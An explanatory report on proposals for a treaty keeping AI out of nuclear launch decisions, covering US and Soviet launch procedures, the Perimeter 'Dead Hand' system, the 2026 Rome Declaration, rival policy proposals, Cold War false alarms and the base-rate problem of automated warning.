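# A treaty to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions: the calls, the diplomacy and the obstacles

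## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could a machine take part?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to its forces. Computers have been part of NC3 since the Cold War, mostly in sensing, planning and guidance. The decision to launch has stayed with people, apart from one disputed exception in the Soviet Union. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and religious leaders meeting in Rome called for a treaty to keep that decision with people. Several nuclear-armed governments say they accept the principle, but none is negotiating such a treaty.

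Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon states. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. A promise among the P5 would therefore not cover the other four arsenals.

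Most of what the public knows about launch procedures concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, writes that age is perhaps the biggest single strain on the network, because many of these systems are far past their planned lifespans. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising them will cost about $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. That programme is one reason the use of AI in the network has become a practical question.

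### A launch in the United States, step by step

Suppose Russia fires long-range missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites in high orbits detect the launches, and early-warning radars track the missiles in flight. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment then combines the readings. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, so a fault in one type of sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

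If the sensors indicate an attack, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary, the country's top military officer (the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) and other commanders. They give the President their assessment and explain the options, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion paper on launch authority. A military aide who stays close to the President carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the President can also ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative.

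In the United States, only the President can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

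The next step is authentication, in which the President gives military officials a set of personal codes, reportedly printed on a card called the "biscuit". The President then sends the launch order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft help carry orders to the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Crews in underground control centres fire the land-based missiles, and an airborne command post can launch them remotely if those crews are dead.

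That backup has fed false rumours of an automatic American trigger. Missile crews must answer a computer prompt every six hours. If they don't, the missiles start checking for a command from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that a missed prompt leads to more inquiries, and nothing fires until someone outside sends a valid launch code.

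A missile from Russian territory needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to shore might need half that. If the President wants to fire back before the attack damages US weapons and command posts, every step of the decision and launch has to fit within that time, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes. The option of firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands is called launch on warning. It has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and successive administrations have kept it despite heavy criticism. Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned the option since 2020.

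No rule requires the President to meet the deadline. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, so the United States could "ride out" an attack and retaliate later. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on a prompt launch. Critics want to eliminate the option of a prompt launch because a rushed president might act on a false alarm. Its defenders reply that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some scenarios for nuclear use, leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate.

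The argument for more AI is based on the case where a leader has only ten minutes to decide. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast, who went on to criticise the idea, said advocates believe software can find a signal in noisy data faster than people can and offer the leader a list of possible responses.

### What machines do now, and what AI would change

The term AI covers two different kinds of software here. In a rule-based system, programmers specify in advance what output the system should produce for given inputs. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, explains that such systems have been in NC3 since the Cold War and work well when inputs are predictable, but become unreliable in complex or uncertain situations. Their early uses included missile targeting, guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Some automation in early-warning systems also supplied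 information to people, who then judged whether an attack was under way.

Machine-learning software derives patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by hand. Deep learning, the branch behind large language models such as ChatGPT, does this with many layers of artificial neurons. These models can handle a far wider range of inputs than hand-written rules can. But Saltini (2025) stresses in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that people cannot readily trace how a model got from its input to its output.

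Anyone drafting a treaty has to distinguish automation in general from systems trained on data. A ban on all automation in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would outlaw the guidance computer in every missile, while a ban that covered only systems trained on data would permit a doomsday machine built from simple if-then rules.

The table lists the steps of a US launch in order. The last column describes what removing people from each step would mean.

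| Step | Machines today | AI under study or in use | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars sense launches and track missiles | Spotting launch preparations in satellite images; identifying objects | Software declares a launch, and no operator looks at the data |
| Assessment | Computers merge data from independent sensors; officers assess it | Faster vetting of possible launches; telling types of attack apart | A software verdict of "attack" triggers the next step directly |
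| Conference | Secure links connect the President and commanders | A live picture of events from many sensors | No conference takes place |
| Options | Planners prepare strike plans in advance, with software support | Comparing courses of action | Software picks the plan |
| Decision | None: the President decides | None known; Shanahan sees no evidence that any state intends it | Software orders a strike when set conditions hold |
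| Authentication | Codes identify the President | None known; US law says AI should not compromise the validation of orders | A machine issues valid codes itself |
| Transmission | Satellites and aircraft relay the order | Cybersecurity for NC3 networks | Transmitters broadcast the order with no sender |
| Firing | Computers guide missiles; crews or an airborne post launch them | None known for the act of launching | Missiles fire on a signal, without crews |

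Public evidence suggests that very little of the third column is in service. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Similarly, Dumbacher reports that most upgrades in the modernisation programme replace analogue equipment with digital equipment and do not necessarily add machine learning. She thinks the likely exceptions are planning systems, the integration of intelligence data, and early warning. Even in early warning, the shortage of high-quality training data is an obstacle.

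Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. But he thought AI was likely to enter NC3 over the next decade. He considered it almost certain that AI in conventional sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools would indirectly shape the information a president receives, possibly without the president knowing. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A president who makes the launch decision personally could therefore still be relying on a machine's judgement.

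Some officials who worked on American policy want AI in most of the system. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in 2021, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, and he would restrict it only in the decision to use the weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says he wants the Pentagon to use large language models to study how conflicts might escalate.

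Almost all of this evidence is American. Saltini believes that all P5 states are considering AI for functions that could affect nuclear decisions, but official documents are scarce and the United States is the most open of the five. The Irregular Warfare Center, citing a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that China is putting AI into warship management and using large language models to evaluate threats. Neither use shows how China would decide on a nuclear launch. The lack of reports of nuclear AI in China or Russia is weak evidence that there is none.

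### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

A Soviet system called Perimeter is the closest any state is known to have come to an automated launch decision, and it needed no machine learning.

In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. According to Podvig's (2025) reconstruction in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, an alarm would lead to a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not give one. They would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then could choose not to respond.

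Waiting had an obvious weakness. An enemy might kill the leadership first, in what strategists call a decapitating strike, and the order would never come. Soviet designers began work on an answer in the 1970s. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, sets out three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the leader:

- The leader has authorised this type of retaliation in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
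- The command system's equipment confirms that it has no contact with the leader.
- Detectors, apparently including seismic ones, record nuclear explosions on national territory.

Once all three conditions hold, a central or reserve command post can launch with its own codes. If other links have failed, Perimeter sends the order by command rockets, which broadcast it over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can fire on that signal without any action by their crews.

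Experts disagree about what happens between the third condition being met and the first rocket launching. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the system automatically detected the explosions and the break in communications, formed a launch order with unlock codes, and transmitted it to the rockets, and that a small team had to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures". He also described a rehearsal on 13 November 1984, in which a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

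In later accounts, the people in the bunker have more to do. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted by The War Zone, said in 2009 that three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. According to a magazine account from the same year, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system would shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack. If the line went dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

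Podvig's research explains part of the confusion. The designers originally planned an automatic mode in which, once someone activated Perimeter, the rockets would take off unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners rejected it because they feared they might be unable to stop the process. In the 1980s officials discussed another automatic mode, which the leadership would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. Soviet documents show that this idea lacked support among top leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated in such a mode. He says it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

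Blair and Podvig agree on Dead Hand's rockets, its sensors and the presence of a crew, but they disagree about whether that crew exercises judgement or just follows a procedure. Podvig's account is better supported for the Soviet period because the documents back it. Still, according to the 2001 chapter, there is almost no public information about the Russian command system, and the chapter relies heavily on Blair's own later work. Other specialists have kept to the older description. RAND, the US research institute, has called Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders.

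Perimeter's present condition is even harder to establish. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* cites two conflicting Russian statements. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, wrote that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had even improved, but did not describe how anyone would activate it. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. It is not publicly known whether any of the upgrades changed the officers' role.

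Perimeter is also a case of pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises a subordinate or a system in advance to launch if stated conditions arise. The United States practised it too. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on US soil. The American version left the decision to officers. On Podvig's reading Perimeter did the same, while on Blair's it left the decision mostly to a machine. A treaty that required "a human decision" would have to specify whether a conditional decision made hours earlier counts.

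### Terms that a treaty would depend on

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents often call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems". A typical example is a drone that searches an area and picks out vehicles to strike. Launch software would instead determine whether to fire at all, quite possibly at targets that planners had chosen years before.

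A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person approves the action. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it, and from full automation, where people have no part. The Soviet plan to launch unless someone sent a stop order would have put a human on the loop, as would any scheme that gave a president a few minutes to cancel a strike that software had already begun.

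Human control is the broader principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. Governments disagree about how much it must cover. Since 2022, the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, which extends from the warning data to the launch crews. A promise about the decision alone is much narrower, because a government could keep it while software ran the other seven steps in the table.

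Governments can also choose between a treaty and a political declaration. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, was a treaty. A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal obligation. Governments can agree on one quickly, and a later government can drop it without breaching international law. The best-known example in this field is a sentence on human control that the American and Chinese leaders both endorsed in November 2024. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, counted it as a success for diplomacy with China but told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". With either form, governments would have to negotiate separately over verification, the means by which each side checks that the others comply.

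## Who is calling for a treaty, and what would it prohibit?

The best-known demand for a treaty is a single sentence in the Rome Declaration of July 2026, and it is looser than some press reports suggested. Most earlier proposals were for governments to make a public declaration or change their policy, rather than sign a treaty. Backers of those proposals also disagree about how much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) should be off limits to AI.

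### The Rome Declaration

The declaration came out of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held from 14 to 16 July 2026. James Muller, an 83-year-old retired cardiologist, spent two years organising it. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI doprowadzi do nowej Hiroszimy* (2026), he held talks with representatives of the Vatican, the United States, Russia and the UN, and invitations went to all nine nuclear-armed states. Muller co-founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) names a second initiator, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which had met in Chicago a year earlier. Free Times' *Vatican Hosts Global Summit of Nobel Laureates, AI Experts and Former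 Leaders* (2026) lists among the partners the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation that works against nuclear weapons.

The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence. Two months earlier, Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he wrote that people must not delegate decisions on the use of force to automated processes. More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among them, along with former heads of state and 20 AI leaders, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their attendance does not show that those companies want a treaty.

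Accounts differ on who signed. Angelus News reported more than 200 signatories, which is also the number usually given for attendance. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed at Rome's city hall on 16 July. The whole assembly probably adopted the text while a smaller group signed it at the ceremony. Nobel peace laureates Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, were among the signatories. Members of the public can now add their names on the assembly's website. The declaration does not bind any government.

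### What the treaty clause covers

*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the declaration adopted by participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, states as a principle that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control, and launch systems". The treaty's stated purpose is to ensure "that meaningful human control is maintained". Two versions of the declaration are in circulation. They word the principle slightly differently, but the treaty clause is identical in both.

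Some reporters combined the two sentences. Böhm (2026), in *Dringende Warnung aus Castel Gandolfo*, told German readers that the declaration demands a strict ban in international law on autonomous AI decisions about nuclear use. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine, instead quoted the "reckless integration" wording. Clarke's version is the accurate one, and the difference affects what a government would have to give up.

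A ban on automated launch decisions is absolute but narrow, because it leaves the other steps of a launch open to software. The treaty clause covers much more of the system, since software that reads radar data, for example, could count as part of command and control. But the clause prohibits only "reckless" integration, which implies that some integration is acceptable. The participants did not define where the line falls, and no government is likely to describe its own programme as reckless.

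The clause's stated purpose offers a partial test, which is that integration is reckless if it takes meaningful control away from people. But "meaningful control" is also undefined. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists the problem of defining meaningful human control as a recurrent theme of the meeting.

The two sentences also cover different technology, since the principle applies to any "automated system" and the treaty clause applies to artificial intelligence. An automatic trigger like the one Soviet planners rejected for Perimeter would violate the principle, but the treaty would ban it only if the drafters counted rule-based software as AI.

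The participants did not say which states would have to join, where they would negotiate or how anyone would check compliance. They also set no deadline for the AI treaty, although they wanted talks on eliminating nuclear weapons to follow a "time-bound framework". The adopted text makes no specific demand about autonomous weapons in general, although the long title that Vatican News used for the declaration mentions them (Lubov, 2026, *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*).

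The participants also use the declaration to ask each nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which check whether AI could manipulate its nuclear forces or help someone take control of them. They also want governments to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning. Longer decision times would ease the pressure to rely on software, whatever a treaty said about AI.

### Earlier proposals

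In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that Washington declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to do the same. But the commission's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons and favours AI in early warning.

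The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such statements, but argued that the statements could still help because a government that believes its rivals are not building risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, which is not quite right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise changes nothing. Their argument works if each government would prefer restraint as long as it expected restraint from the others. They also conceded that a political agreement would probably not sway leaders who trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

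A more detailed plan followed in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of unofficial meetings between experts from the P5 countries. The plan, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), would allow AI to support decisions but not to replace human judgement. Part of it reads like a treaty, listing things that "parties undertake" not to do. But the two organisations ask only for a political declaration by the P5 leaders, which the UN Security Council could endorse and other nuclear-armed states could join later. They thought this was achievable, and listed reasons why anything more would be hard, including secrecy, mistrust and the fear of losing a strategic edge.

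About 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago in July 2025 for the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) calls for nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control of their nuclear command systems and give leaders more time to judge whether information is reliable, but it does not call for an AI treaty. Because humans are also fallible, it calls for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would end the American president's sole authority to order their use, so it is arguably a bigger demand than anything the declaration says about AI.

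The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, asks for an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people back it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The call covers AI in general and includes a ban on handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI only as an example. The organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line, so the signatories cannot all be counted as supporters of a nuclear treaty.

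The Rome participants' call for a treaty specifically on AI in nuclear systems was therefore new, but they were less precise than their predecessors about what it should contain. Nikita Gryazin similarly describes the Chicago proposals as more specific in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take time, and he wants governments to start with voluntary measures.

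### Four possible prohibitions

The proposals fall into four groups according to what they would prohibit. Several organisations appear in more than one group because they want more than one kind of limit.

| What states would give up | Main backers | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a machine order a launch | NSCAI; the Rome participants | NSCAI: separate national statements. Rome: a principle, alongside a treaty with a wider reach |
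| Letting AI take over steps critical to the decision | Future of Life Institute and its partner; Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association | The institute: a P5 declaration. Kimball: coordinated action or, ideally, a binding agreement |
| Using AI anywhere in NC3 | IPPNW | A commitment by all nine states; no particular legal form |
| Using AI to attack another state's NC3 | Future of Life Institute and its partner; the Rome participants | The institute: a P5 declaration. Rome: action by states, outside the treaty clause |

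**No machine may order a launch.** This rule has the broadest support. Shortly before the Rome assembly, three laureates in physics and chemistry gave the same warning at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), an annual gathering in Germany. The rule is also easy for governments to accept, since there is no public evidence that any of them plans to hand the decision to AI. Critics consider it weak for the same reason. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on AI launching weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. At a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), experts voiced concern about AI in every role related to the decision, including analysis and real-time monitoring of events. They knew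 of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add more AI to NC3.

A ban on AI in steps critical to the decision would, taken literally, keep it out of early warning, assessment and the preparation of options. The best-developed proposals would allow AI in some of these steps, with barriers around it.

Kimball told the Rome assembly that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "clearly insufficient". In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) calls for "firebreaks", built-in barriers that stop a system from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also bar AI from choosing targets, both in prepared war plans and in those revised by commanders during a war. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball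 (2026) added independent audits and regular reporting by military officials.

The Future of Life Institute and its partner likewise want an air gap (no network connection) between the launch command and the systems that provide warning and advice. If a state uses probabilistic AI to detect threats, they want its output compared with a separate source of information. An air gap would stop faulty warning software from sending an order itself, but a president could still believe the software's false warning of an attack. The institute and its partner acknowledge that even if AI were excluded from command functions, the officials who brief a leader would probably use it to gather their material and might trust it too much.

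Limits on targeting and analysis would restrict uses of AI that the military already values. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from the quoted passage how much of that work is nuclear.

IPPNW takes the strictest position. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* says the nine nuclear-armed states "must not integrate AI" into nuclear command and control. IPPNW also went to the Rome assembly to argue for a permanent firewall between AI and nuclear weapons systems. One practical advantage of a total ban is that nobody would need to decide which uses are reckless or critical.

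The ban's scope depends on whether it covers nuclear command and control (NC2) or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which Shanahan warns people often confuse. In US doctrine, NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, while NC3 also includes the sensors and networks that make this possible. A ban limited to NC2 could still allow AI in the satellites and radars. IPPNW's reference to a firewall suggests that it means NC3.

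The main argument against a total ban is that it would rule out uses of AI that might make accidents less likely. The NSCAI commissioners wanted AI to compare readings from several sensors, partly because this could eliminate false detections. A total ban would also cover AI software that defends NC3 networks against hackers. IPPNW responds that AI could speed up warfare and leave leaders even less time to decide. AI could have both effects, so a total ban makes sense only if the added dangers outweigh the benefit of catching false alarms and intrusions.

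**No AI-enabled attacks on another state's NC3.** A state could break this limit even if it kept AI out of its own launch system. The Future of Life Institute and its partner want states to promise not to manipulate data about the readiness of nuclear forces, spread poisoned datasets (deliberately corrupted training data) or launch cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis hotlines. The Rome participants want states to prevent AI-assisted attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure. In their section on disarmament, they also oppose all cyber operations against NC3, with or without AI.

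Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Gryazin points out that AI and cyber tools make it harder to tell a technical fault from manipulated data or a deliberate attack. A state whose warning network failed in a crisis might not know whether a rival had broken the promise.

### Would a human-control rule legitimise nuclear weapons?

Some disarmament advocates distrust the whole approach because agreeing that only a person may order a nuclear strike implies that such an order can be permissible. Nuclear-armed states could then present a well-supervised arsenal as responsible, and offer the new rule as a substitute for the disarmament negotiations that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to pursue.

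Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the draft of General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, but explained that it supported the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". It called for human control until states eliminate the weapons completely, and added that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament.

IPPNW's leaders go further and call for abolishing the weapons themselves. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, said after the Rome assembly that this is necessary because the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems is well under way and "cannot be reversed". But IPPNW also demands that governments keep AI out of nuclear command. If integration really is irreversible, a treaty against it comes too late, so the demand makes more sense as an attempt to stop further integration while the campaign for abolition continues.

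Supporters of a human-control rule mostly agree that abolition is the goal, and defend the rule as an interim measure. The Chicago signatories wrote that only eliminating nuclear weapons would truly remove the risk, and presented their proposals as steps that could support that longer effort. Gryazin says practical measures can reduce the danger immediately while broader negotiations remain blocked. The Rome participants called for the AI treaty and, in the same document, rejected the "normalization" of nuclear weapons as permanent instruments of security.

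Neither Zimbabwe nor the laureates offered evidence on whether such a rule would slow disarmament. The interim argument seems stronger in the short run, because refusing the rule would not remove any warheads. A treaty could also include a sentence like Zimbabwe's in its preamble, but nuclear-armed states might object. Kimball reports that at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the P5 forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. Wording that would reassure abolitionists could therefore make nuclear-armed states less likely to join.

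## What could go wrong if machines made or shaped the decision?

Much of the case for keeping people in charge of nuclear launches comes from Cold War false alarms, when warning computers showed attacks that were not happening and people caught the mistake in time. Evidence on modern AI is newer and thinner. It comes mainly from simulated crises and survey experiments, and journalists have sometimes misreported it.

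### Two false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack under way. One of them, inside a mountain in Colorado, was the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Officers opened a threat assessment conference, the last stage before a call that would have brought in President Carter. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters took off from bases in the US and Canada. The president's airborne command post took off without him.

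Meanwhile, duty officers contacted radar sites and checked the satellite data directly. Neither source showed any missiles, and the officers ended the conference after about six minutes. The "attack" came from exercise data simulating a Soviet strike, usually described as a training tape, which had got into the computers that ran the live warning displays. The Air Force later built a facility where staff could test software away from the live system.

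The error arose in the computers that processed and distributed the data, not in the sensors, so four command centres saw the same false picture and seemed to confirm it for one another. Officers found the mistake because they could bypass the computers and check the original readings. In June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts on the warning displays, and bomber crews started their engines before officers again established that there was no attack.

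The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm began with its sensors. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more alarms followed, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

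Petrov decided the alarm was false and, by his own account, phoned his superiors to say so. He gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles would not yet have been in their view. He later described the decision as a fifty-fifty guess. Investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

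Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered retaliation immediately. Podvig's reconstruction of Soviet procedure makes an immediate order less likely, because the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov was probably one safeguard among several, but he had an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the warning system lacked.

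In a less famous case from the same year, software only gave advice and people made every decision. Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to a 1990 American intelligence review cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, the officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's biased output contributed to a war scare that autumn, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

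### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As an illustration, since nobody knows the true numbers, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real in 99 cases out of 1,099, or about 9% of the time. Written as a formula:

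P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.09

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Real alarms per 100 million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Perfect detection | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors must agree, and their errors are independent | 98 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
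| Two sensors must agree, but 1% of false alarms affect both | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| One sensor in a crisis, with a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of attack | 99,000 | 999 | 99% |

If software launched missiles whenever the first system raised an alarm, it would start about ten wars by mistake for every real attack it answered. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 17%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would greatly help an officer who can look for more evidence, but half of all automatic launches would still be mistakes.

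The best reply to this argument is to make software wait until two sensors with unrelated errors both raise an alarm. Nearly every such alarm would be real, as the fourth row shows, and the US warning system uses two types of sensor for this reason. But the result depends on the errors being unrelated. In the fifth row, a tiny overlap is enough to make about one double alarm in eleven false. The 1979 exercise data produced a false picture without any sensor error, and designers cannot easily estimate how often a kind of failure will happen if they have not thought of it.

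The last row shows why not every alarm should be dismissed: in a severe crisis, an alarm from the same equipment deserves far more belief. But somebody has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, which is roughly the job Soviet officials gave to VRYAN. A biased estimate would make a false alarm look convincing. A government that can still retaliate after an attack, for example from submarines, also loses much less by waiting than by launching in error.

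### When software only gives advice

Most governments and campaigners want a person to make the final decision, but that person may still trust a machine too readily, a problem called automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position would simply trust the computer. Petrov had good reason to doubt his system because it was new and unreliable. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct answers for ten years would have less reason to doubt it. Better software could therefore make fewer errors, but each one would be harder to catch.

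Kimball sees a related problem in AI that merges many data sources into a single picture of events. Quoting Shanahan, he warns that this "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. In 1979 officers could check with individual radar sites. If a model has combined hundreds of inputs in a way nobody can trace, officers may have no equally simple check. Kimball also worries about software that offers a president a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses, because a president with only minutes to decide may never consider an option the menu leaves out.

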